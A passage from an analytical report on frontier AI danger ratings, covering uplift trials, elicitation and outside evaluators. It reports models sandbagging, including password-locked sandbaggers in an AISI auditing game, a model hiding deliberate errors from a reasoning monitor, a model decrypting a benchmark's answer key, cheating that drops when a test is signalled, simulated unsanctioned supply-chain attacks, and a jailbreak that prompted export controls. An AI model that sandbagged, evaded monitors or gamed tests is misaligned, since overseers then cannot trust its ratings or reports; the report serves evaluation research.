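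A larger study of work on a computer did find a large effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% for novices with only the internet to over 17% for those with models. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

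The two studies used many of the same models, including Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so better models can't explain why uplift was so much larger in the computer-based study than in the laboratory trial. One likely reason is that novices can't tell good advice from bad. In the laboratory trial, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task. Participants with models asked for materials sooner, but were about as likely as those without to ask for the right ones. Written advice is also a poor substitute for seeing how something is done, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

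A trial's result also depends on how it is scored. A grader can give credit for each good part of a plan, but an experiment ends if the cells die in the second round. When Hong and colleagues counted partial progress, their results also favoured the models. The result depends, too, on what the control group already has. In the one set of tasks where Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the key scientific paper, novices with models did no better than the rest (53.4% against 58.2%), perhaps because much of a model's value lies in finding such a paper.

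Neither study shows the most people could get out of these models. Models working alone often outscored the novices using them. In the laboratory, people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Uplift could therefore grow with practice or better software, even if the model stayed the same.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. This is a reason to doubt the restrictions on models in 2025, but it isn't evidence about whether the models' danger ratings were right.

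### From novices to experts

Anthropic has since moved its trials towards people with more training, because it already treats its strongest models as able to help novices with known weapons. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, notes that the rating now depends on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work. The system card for Opus 4.5 lists a virology trial aimed at ASL-4, the safety level above the one Anthropic applied to Opus 4. Anthropic ran two further trials for Mythos Preview in 2026.

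The participants in both trials were biologists with doctorate-level training but no expertise in weapons, according to *CB Threat Models*, a web summary of Anthropic's evaluations. In one trial, they wrote a protocol for a virology task. *Section 2*, another summary, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per protocol for participants using Mythos Preview, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In the other trial, participants planned a biological catastrophe, and the graders found no plan that was both credible and greatly improved by the model.

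The fall from 6.6 failures to 4.3 is a warning sign, but it is hard to convert into a level of danger. A protocol with four fatal mistakes still fails, as one with seven does, unless the person using it can find and correct them. Experts are better at that, which is a reason to expect more uplift for them than for novices. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* adds that experts can use AI agents to test and improve far more designs than before. But experts also have less to learn from a model, so it may help them less.

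RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* offers some evidence that novices gain more from AI in hacking than people with technical backgrounds do. Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and participants with technical backgrounds did so 1.4 times faster. Neither difference was statistically significant, and comparing only those who finished can mislead, since AI may help slower people finish. Half of the participants with AI had requests refused, and 40% of those participants had to follow up three or more times. The study therefore measured the models together with their safeguards, which makes it less useful for rating what the models can do.

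### Were the precautionary ratings false alarms?

The laboratory trial is the best available check on the precautionary biology ratings of 2025, and there is a good case that those ratings were false alarms. The trial included Opus 4, one of the models that received such a rating. Participants had the kind of basic scientific background that the thresholds describe, and they were given unfiltered models, a fully equipped laboratory and eight weeks. They could combine three companies' models, so any one model would probably have helped them less. When Parry and colleagues told their forecasters the result, 26 of the 65 who replied lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

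One objection to the trial is that it measured the wrong thing. A real attacker might have more laboratory experience, study in the evenings and ask other people for help. The trial excluded people with that experience and forbade outside study and help. It also left out obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and planning the whole project, where a model's written advice may be most useful. Participants used general-purpose models without specialist biological software. However, the trial also made some of the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the equipment, simplified the cloning and didn't ask anyone to join the steps into a single project, so even the nine who succeeded were a long way from making a weapon.

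The second case is the stronger defence of the decisions, because a precautionary rating means only that a danger remains possible, and a trial that could easily miss a doubling cannot rule that danger out. But the result makes it less likely that the mid-2025 models had actually reached the threshold. It has little bearing on the High rating for Astra, a much newer model, and even less on Anthropic's judgement about CB-2, which concerns novel weapons.

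### Results that arrive too late

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. GPT-5 came out during the trial, so participants had it for only the last two weeks, and they had Opus 4.1 for only the last five days. Luca Righetti, a co-author, writes in a post for METR (2026) that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and that it took a team of four more than a year, whereas developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Money was a smaller obstacle than time, since the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million he gives for LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions.

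Late results are more useful when they show large uplift than when they show little. If novices had gained a great deal from the models of 2025, developers could have assumed that they would gain at least as much from later ones. But a finding of little or no uplift doesn't show that later models will also give little. Trials of Opus 4, for example, can't confirm or refute the claim in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* that Mythos-level biological abilities are advanced enough to be misused to create dangerous weapons.

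Righetti proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check how well the quick tests used at each release predict what people can do with a model's help. He accepts that this approach works only if a developer can tighten the safeguards afterwards, which rules it out for open-weight models. It also requires quick tests on which new models don't already score near the maximum.

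Parry and colleagues' forecasters expect slow change. Their median forecast for the group with models is a 7% success rate if someone repeats the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. They had overestimated the first result, but most forecasters have underestimated how fast benchmark scores rise, so it is hard to know whether these predictions are too high or too low. Righetti advises developers to build and test their safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good request filters probably take months to develop.

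## Experiments on abilities that tests fail to show

A capable model can do badly in a test for three reasons. The testers may not give it the tools, time or training it needs to show its full ability. It may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently from how it would with a real user, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Or it may deliberately do worse than it can, which is called sandbagging. Each of these can lead a developer to miss a danger, but how an attacker would get at the ability depends on the reason. An attacker has to build better tools if the testers' tools were poor, but may not have to do anything if the model held back because it recognised a test, since the model would no longer be in one.

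### What better tools, more time and further training add

Better scaffolding alone can nearly double a score. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults that a model has to repair. The model solved about 33% of them with a simple scaffold, while the best public scaffold reached 62.2%. The best scaffolds often include special prompts for finding the fault and writing test cases, and let the model try again. An attacker would tailor a scaffold to the target in much the same way, so the higher score is a better guide to what an attacker could do. If a developer had set an indicative threshold of 50% on this test, the model would have reached it only with the better scaffold.

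More computing time also helps, though more on some kinds of task than others. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger token budgets, a way to condense their earlier work, and repeated chances to submit an answer. Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical questions, rose only slightly. The models may have lacked the knowledge, although the scaffold or the grading could also explain this. If missing knowledge is the reason, tight limits distort hacking tests more than biology quizzes, because a model can try an exploit, see it fail and correct it. That would fit GPT-5.6 Sol's higher score on recent V8 flaws when it hit fewer limits. The paper calls its results a conservative lower bound because it used one simple scaffold and no elaborate search methods.

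Further training can raise the score of a model that is not hiding any ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary model on one correct solution to a hard science question, and its accuracy on a test of such questions rose by 10 percentage points. Another ordinary model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks after training on one worked example. It gained just as much when the example came from a programming test, so the training apparently helped it in some general way and did not just teach it the answers.

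Attackers can now get help with elicitation from other AI systems. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models built scaffolds for weaker ones in 72 runs on tasks that involve working out what other people believe. The builders typically checked their work only five times, yet the gains were large and reliable. The gains were smaller when the weaker model was more capable, because it left fewer errors to correct. That is mildly reassuring about the newest models but less so about older ones, because a developer that rated a model last year tested it with last year's scaffolds, and an attacker can use this year's models to build better scaffolds. Nobody has shown that the gains would be as large in hacking or biology.

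*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that testers put about as much effort into elicitation as a motivated bad actor would. It says some further improvement is always possible, so testers have no clear point at which to stop. Exceeding any attacker's effort would be more cautious, but the paper calls that probably excessive. According to *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its time-horizon study and less on the others, and METR treats the results as lower bounds. A criminal group could easily spend longer on a target it cared about.

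Academic research is also a limited guide to what the best AI systems can do. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* cites an audit of 4,766 papers by Gringras and Salahshoor, which found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the frontier on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. For scale, Mowshowitz writes that a five-point gain on Anthropic's version of the index roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a task. The audit measured how far published claims trail the best available conditions, so a developer can't use it to estimate how much its own model would gain from a better scaffold. But it suggests that a paper reporting that models lack a dangerous ability is weak support for a low rating.

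### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness has become much more common. In September 2025, researchers reported that it rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental OpenAI training run. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites evidence that training for capability alone led OpenAI's o3 to reason about how it was being assessed, so developers don't need to teach this awareness.

In November 2026, Anthropic also tested Mythos 5.2 for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In its automated behavioural audit, an investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript for this awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the awareness to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32%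 for Opus 5. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. Anthropic had written that the behavioural effects in an earlier model, Sonnet 5, were so far only modest. According to Help Net Security, it now says that the 5.2 models' frequent suspicion of a test makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

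An outside experiment suggests that the effects may no longer be modest. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another blogger, peralice (2026), tested Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempts models to cheat. The cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, chosen because it seemed likely to be revealing, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

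All of these were tests of behaviour, so they are weaker evidence about tests of ability. If a model recognises a hacking exercise but still tries its best, as students do in an exam, its score is a good measurement. The 43% therefore doesn't mean that 43% of Mythos 5.2's ability scores are too low. But if one line in a prompt can change what a model does, a developer can't assume that it makes the same effort in a test as in real use. The developer could measure the effect on the rating directly by running the same dangerous tasks with and without signs of a test and comparing the scores. Without such a comparison, low scores are open to the objection that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made about some of Anthropic's capability tests of Mythos Preview. It argued that the model plausibly often recognised these tests, and that the testers may not have brought out its full ability.

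A model's awareness that it is being tested can also raise its score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised that it was taking a test of finding obscure facts on the web and decrypted the answers. A developer that counted these cases as successes would overrate the model's ability to search, though decrypting an answer key might be worth noting in an assessment of its hacking ability.

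### Hiding a known ability from testers

To find out whether testers can recover a hidden ability, researchers need a model whose true ability they already know. Since 2024 they have used password-locking, which trains a model to do badly unless its input contains a particular piece of text. The model's score with the password shows its true ability. Earlier studies found that training on a few correct examples could unlock such models, but they focused less on whether testers could tell a locked model from an ordinary one.

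Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, studied that question through a contest. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models, two of which scored at least 10 percentage points below their real ability on one or more tests. Cedar was a large model that imitated a much smaller one on many kinds of task. Oak underperformed only on hacking exercises, and its password was a small change in how the prompt laid out the available tools. The other three models did not underperform, but the red team gave two of them odd habits, such as using many double negatives or switching languages, to attract suspicion.

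A "blue team" of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours and could not train the models. Its members used AI tools to help them read transcripts and tried many prompts that might raise a score, including Bible verses. They also used probes, which are simple tools for detecting signs of deception in a model's internal activity. In the second phase, they had 80 more hours and could train the models. To be right, they had to be at least 90% confident that a sandbagging model was sandbagging and no more than 50% confident that an ordinary model was.

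| Model | What it was | Confidence in sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Ordinary, with odd habits | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Ordinary, with odd habits | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Ordinary | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would typically get two or three right. The team caught one of the two sandbaggers in each phase, but it also wrongly labelled all three ordinary models as sandbaggers in the first phase and two of them in the second. One team and five models are too few to estimate error rates, and Taylor and colleagues think the team exaggerated its confidence to meet the rules of the game.

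The testers missed that Cedar was hiding abilities because its wrong answers looked like the honest errors of a weak model. After the first phase, they wrote that it was the only model they would deploy. Yew was a weak model that the red team had padded with inactive layers to make it look bigger, and the testers distrusted it because they expected more from a model of that size. They were right about Oak, but partly for a mistaken reason, since they were most suspicious of its reasoning scores, where it was hiding nothing. The probes flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, so the testers didn't trust them.

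Training on a single correct solution to a task restored both sandbaggers' hidden ability on that task. This exposed Cedar in the second phase. The testers ran out of time to try it on the hacking exercises, so they did not catch Oak. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points. The password had raised it by only 13, so the training probably did more than undo the sandbagging. Other kinds of training were less reliable. Training Oak on different tasks had no effect on its hacking score, and training the models not to refuse harmful requests improved neither sandbagger.

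Ordinary models also improved after training on a correct example, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This uncertainty hardly matters for a danger rating. If one example brings out a dangerous ability, the developer should rate the model on the higher score, whether the model was hiding the ability or earlier tests had failed to bring it out. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training because removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it.

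This kind of training requires a correct example of the dangerous task, however. Testers have plenty of examples for hacking because they can use published exploits. For CB-2, a correct example would be a design for a novel weapon, which nobody should produce. Developers could instead reward the model for its better attempts, but this wouldn't work if the model never made a good attempt. Training can also produce a false alarm. After training on one example, nearly every model in the contest almost never lost to a perfect tic-tac-toe player. This was because the opponent always made the same moves, so the model only had to repeat the moves it had seen.

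### Trained and natural sandbagging

The red team trained Cedar and Oak to underperform by reflex and did not train any goal into them. This makes them harder to catch in one respect, because they don't reason about whether to underperform, so a monitor that reads their reasoning finds nothing. A model that decided on its own to sandbag might have to work out when to underperform and by how much, and might do so in its written reasoning. In an easier practice game, the red team had made two sandbaggers by training models on answers given under instructions to underperform. One of them made obviously deliberate mistakes. The blue team caught one of the two and raised no false alarms.

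Other results support the same conclusion. When researchers add random noise to the weights of a sandbagging model, its score sometimes rises because the noise disrupts whatever makes it underperform. Taylor and colleagues had earlier seen noise roughly double the scores of models they had told to sandbag. For Cedar and Oak, the best scores under noise were only about 9% higher on tasks where they sandbagged and 4% higher on tasks where they did not.

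A model with its own reasons to sandbag might be harder to unlock than Cedar and Oak, which had no goal to protect and so no reason to resist the training. Such a model could perform well wherever it suspected training and keep sandbagging elsewhere, so the success with a single example may not carry over. On present evidence, trained sandbagging is probably harder to detect from transcripts than sandbagging a model does for its own reasons, but easier to remove by retraining.

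*Propensities Please* (2026) uses a set-up closer to the natural case. The researchers tell a model that its goal is to help as many users as possible, and that a high score on a dangerous-capability test would lead to changes that stop it from helping them. They then present each question as part of a fictional test, say that the model has already answered ten correctly, and warn that any model with more than ten correct answers will go through "sabotage-capability removal". They compare the model's score with its score on a plain version of the task that doesn't mention a test. The model has a reason to hold back and must work out how, but the researchers also tell it to hold back, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would think of this unprompted.

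Taylor and colleagues warn that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove a dangerous ability with shallow training that only hides it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers two kinds of motive. A model might do badly on a test of deception because it is reluctant to be dishonest, or underperform to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

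There is little evidence that released models sandbag without being told to. Anthropic wrote that its monitoring of Opus 5 had found no sandbagging. *Overview*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, mentions one apparent case. But when testers told Mythos 5.2 to sandbag, a monitor of its reasoning sometimes failed to catch it, so the lack of detected cases is only mildly reassuring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

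### Why the problem falls on low ratings

Hidden abilities don't undermine OpenAI's hacking ratings for Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, because both models are already rated Critical, the highest level. A hidden ability can only make a model more dangerous than its developer thinks, so it can mean that a low rating misses a danger, but not that a high rating is a false alarm.

Yet the same models also have low ratings. OpenAI rated Astra below Critical in biology. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.2 to be below CB-2 and, according to Mowshowitz, also places it below Tier 2 in hacking, the level at which a model could carry out cyber operations entirely by itself and develop new forms of attack as it went. Any of these ratings would be in doubt if the model had abilities that its tests failed to show.

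The CB-2 judgement shows how hard it is to allow for hidden abilities. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to write biology reports. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which technical details mattered and how novel its ideas were. Either a real limitation or careful sandbagging would produce this kind of poor judgement. A real limitation is much more likely, since earlier models had the same weakness. Mowshowitz agrees with the rating but asks what result would have changed it. Until Anthropic answers, nobody can calculate how much hidden ability would make the rating wrong.

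Even a top rating may leave some abilities unguarded, because a developer designs its safeguards around the abilities it has seen. If a model rated Critical were also unexpectedly good at attacking industrial equipment, the rating would still be right, but the request filters might let dangerous requests through. But safeguards that a developer applies for other reasons can limit the harm from a rating that is too low. Fable 5.2's filters block most biology research even though Anthropic rates the model below CB-2, so they would still restrict access to a hidden ability to design new weapons.

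A model that its developer rates below every threshold has no such protection, and the danger depends on whether users can bring out an ability that the tests missed. People who use a model through its developer's interface can write better prompts and build better scaffolds, but they usually can't retrain the model as they like. A developer could reasonably worry less about an ability that appears only after retraining, as long as nobody steals the weights. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model the way AISI retrained Oak.

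## Checks by outside evaluators and governments

A second tester of the same model might find a hidden ability that the developer missed, or show that an alarm was false. Medical researchers check this kind of judgement by having two people judge the same cases independently and counting how often they agree. Nobody appears to have done this for danger ratings. Outsiders tested Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5.2, but they mostly reported results and left the rating to the developer.

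### What agreement between two raters would show

A simple count of agreements can make poor raters look reliable if most models get the same rating. In another illustrative example, a developer and an outside body rate the same 100 models, and each calls 24 of them dangerous. They agree on 80 models, but the outside body confirms only 14 of the developer's 24 dangerous ratings. Two raters who each assigned 24 dangerous ratings at random would agree on about 64 models. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, accounts for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.80 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635), or 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

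Even if outside evaluators agreed completely with the developer, the ratings could still be wrong, because both can share the same weaknesses. An outside rating is most useful when the evaluators design their own tests and try for themselves to draw out the system's full capabilities.

In spring 2026, AISI gave the same hacking tests to models from two developers. GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, while OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale and relied on refusals, with looser limits for vetted users, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The two companies had similar outside evidence about ability but made different decisions about whether safeguards could contain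 it, so agreement on a rating doesn't guarantee agreement on who should have access.

### Who tested the three models

AISI published its own report on Mythos Preview but did not say which of Anthropic's thresholds the model had reached.

More outsiders tested Astra, but much of their work wasn't about its danger rating. AISI's contribution to OpenAI's system card covered whether people could monitor the model by reading its reasoning. Gray Swan, a security company, tested how easily instructions hidden in files or web pages could hijack it. Irregular did test hacking ability, which the Critical rating depends on.

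Help Net Security mentions the outside tests of Mythos 5.2 alongside Anthropic's assessment of the risk of unsafe behaviour, so its coverage doesn't show that any tester checked the CB-2 judgement.

| Model | Tester | Time and access | What became public | View of the danger rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | AISI | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt on simulated networks | AISI's own report | Results, no rating |
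| GPT-6 Astra | AISI | "Limited" testing time for four tests without long tasks | Summary in OpenAI's system card | None; the tests concerned monitoring |
| GPT-6 Astra | Irregular | Tests run with OpenAI's cooperation | Irregular's own report | Results, no rating |
| Mythos 5.2 | AISI, Frontier Design, METR | Before release; duration not reported | Anthropic's account of the testing | No reported view on CB-2 |

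The nearest thing to an outside endorsement concerns a different ability, automated AI research. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers, and described METR's testing as consistent with that conclusion. It reported the same for the 5.1 models. These are Anthropic's descriptions of METR's findings, and "consistent with" is weak support, because the results of a test too crude to detect a problem would also be consistent with there being none.

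### What each level of access lets an outsider confirm

Charnock and colleagues divide an evaluator's access into what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells it, and how much time it has. They combine the first two into three access levels.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models |
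| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible word | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also examine all internal activity and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

Mythos Preview and Astra would both seem to qualify for AL3 access, but the four AISI tests in Astra's system card need only the model's answers and reasoning, which is AL1 access.

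AL1 can be enough to overturn a low rating. If an evaluator gets a version without refusals or filters and it builds an exploit that the developer thought impossible, the rating was too low. Confirming a low rating is harder, because the evaluator has to show that better elicitation wouldn't reveal more capability. The most reliable elicitation method in AISI's sandbagging contest was training the model on a correct example, which requires AL3.

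AL2 mainly saves effort and reduces the role of chance. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a multiple-choice question 1% of the time. An evaluator who sees only answers might need hundreds of attempts to notice this, whereas one who sees the probabilities can see the 1% directly. This works less well for a hacking task that takes thousands of steps.

Reading a model's reasoning used to be a good way to tell whether it was unable to do a task, refusing, or failing on purpose, but this may have become less reliable. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI found that Astra could follow instructions about what to put in its reasoning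 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. It also found that summaries of the reasoning were missing from up to 80% of long simulated hacking runs. An outsider who relied on those summaries could easily miss deliberate failures. These experiments show what Astra can do when told to, but they don't show that it fails on purpose without being asked.

Evaluators can't interpret a developer's scores without knowing how it ran its tests. If the developer first trained the model on similar tasks, an outsider who tests the ordinary version may get a lower score and wrongly conclude that the developer exaggerated. Outsiders who see internal results can also question a threshold that looks too high, which would have been useful for the provisional biology thresholds that Astra did not reach. Evaluators also need lasting access, because nobody can repeat a test on a model that the developer has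 replaced.

Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues describe pre-release access ranging from none to more than 20 business days, and note that AISI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. MindStudio, a software company, claims that Apollo had roughly three days with Astra, but nobody else seems to have confirmed this. AISI said that limited time reduced the depth of its own work on Astra. It could not complete the tests in which the model carries out long tasks, and it made no claim about whether the model can be monitored overall.

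AISI was also unable to verify the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards. It had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden help, after six hours of expert work. OpenAI then changed the safeguards and said that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix. AISI's finding was useful because OpenAI could act on it, but it applied to a version that OpenAI had replaced. For the released version, the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the fix worked.

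### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant access to confidential information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what the evaluator publishes. SaferAI gave all 12 companies zero for non-interference with outside reports, which suggests that such influence is normal.

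A private evaluator that depends on developers for its income has a reason not to offend them. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial relationships and to work under standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient evaluator. They also want a waiting period for people who move between evaluators and developers. Alternatives to payment by the company under review are still largely undeveloped.

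AISI doesn't depend on fees, but it does depend on developers for access. It has still published an unfavorable finding about a developer's model. On 28 September 2026, it reported that in simulations Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The finding concerns what Astra tends to do and doesn't change its Critical rating. It came 25 days after release, too late to affect the original decision about access.

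### The June 2026 directive

On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received an order from Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. According to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026), the order required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could use the models, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

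Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the order as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence. The law firm calls this use of export controls unprecedented. The letter gave no reason for the restrictions but cited laws on civilian technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence.

The reason given elsewhere was that hostile users could jailbreak the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces this concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On the day of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had provided only verbal evidence, and described the technique as little more than asking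 the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. If those tests were fair, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself while trying to get its products back on sale, and most of what the public knows about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic.

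The government has described its evidence only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risk of disseminating the model, S&P Global (2026) reported. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, was responsible for such assessments. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the changes and agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have formed that view only after the order. But if Anthropic's account is correct, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the shutdown.

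The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Lutnick wrote that day that the department had examined "diversion risks", the danger of exports ending up with the wrong people, and found the safeguards appropriate. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, citing in a statement the risks they "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 became available again the next day.

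Anthropic had since trained a new request filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and staff to help with testing. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that it was still unclear exactly how the company had addressed the original concerns. According to Axios, part of the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had not taken Amazon's warning seriously.

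The dispute was therefore over the safeguards, not the danger rating. Both sides treated the underlying model as very capable, and the government did not accuse Anthropic in its public statements of rating it too low. The models' return fits this reading, since the less restricted version came back first, to approved organisations. It is harder to explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because the reported bypass concerned the filters on Fable 5.

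Ability still affected the argument indirectly, because a bypass matters more if it unlocks something other tools can't do. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposes rating them on four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first if Anthropic's tests were right, but perhaps high on the third, since it took little more than an ordinary request. Two raters could agree on every score and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

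The episode shows that a government can overrule a developer within hours, which is valuable if a dangerous model is already on sale. But it was a poor way to check developers. Kessler confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision and said the law did not require them to. The Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking which statutes the department relied on and whether it had followed the required procedure. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users at any time.

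The government was not a neutral second rater either. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Amazon, the source of the warning, is one of Anthropic's large investors. These relationships are a reason to want published evidence, though they do not prove that the warning was mistaken or the order vindictive.

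Anthropic argued that recalling a product over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone. It accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. OpenAI faced milder pressure at the same time. DW reported that the government asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, and Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that OpenAI released the model to a short list of approved partners on 26 June.

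### What laws and pledges require

A US executive order of 2 June 2026 directed federal agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could share a model with the government up to 30 days before release. After the Anthropic affair, the scheme may be less voluntary than it looks, because Kessler reminded companies that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow it.

The European Union's code of practice requires developers that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that access can count as appropriate if it matches best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, which they map onto three levels of access, from AL1 (the lowest) to AL3. If they are right, a developer could argue that AL1 access satisfies the code even for a model whose release depends on the evaluators' results.

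California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on disclosure. Illinois goes further and requires annual audits from 2028. Transformer described an Illinois bill from spring 2026 as building on the other two laws by verifying that companies comply with their own safety policies. That kind of audit would catch a developer that skipped a promised test, but it might pass one that followed its procedures and still reached the wrong rating, particularly if its thresholds were vague.

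Companies have also made promises that nobody can enforce in court. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press.

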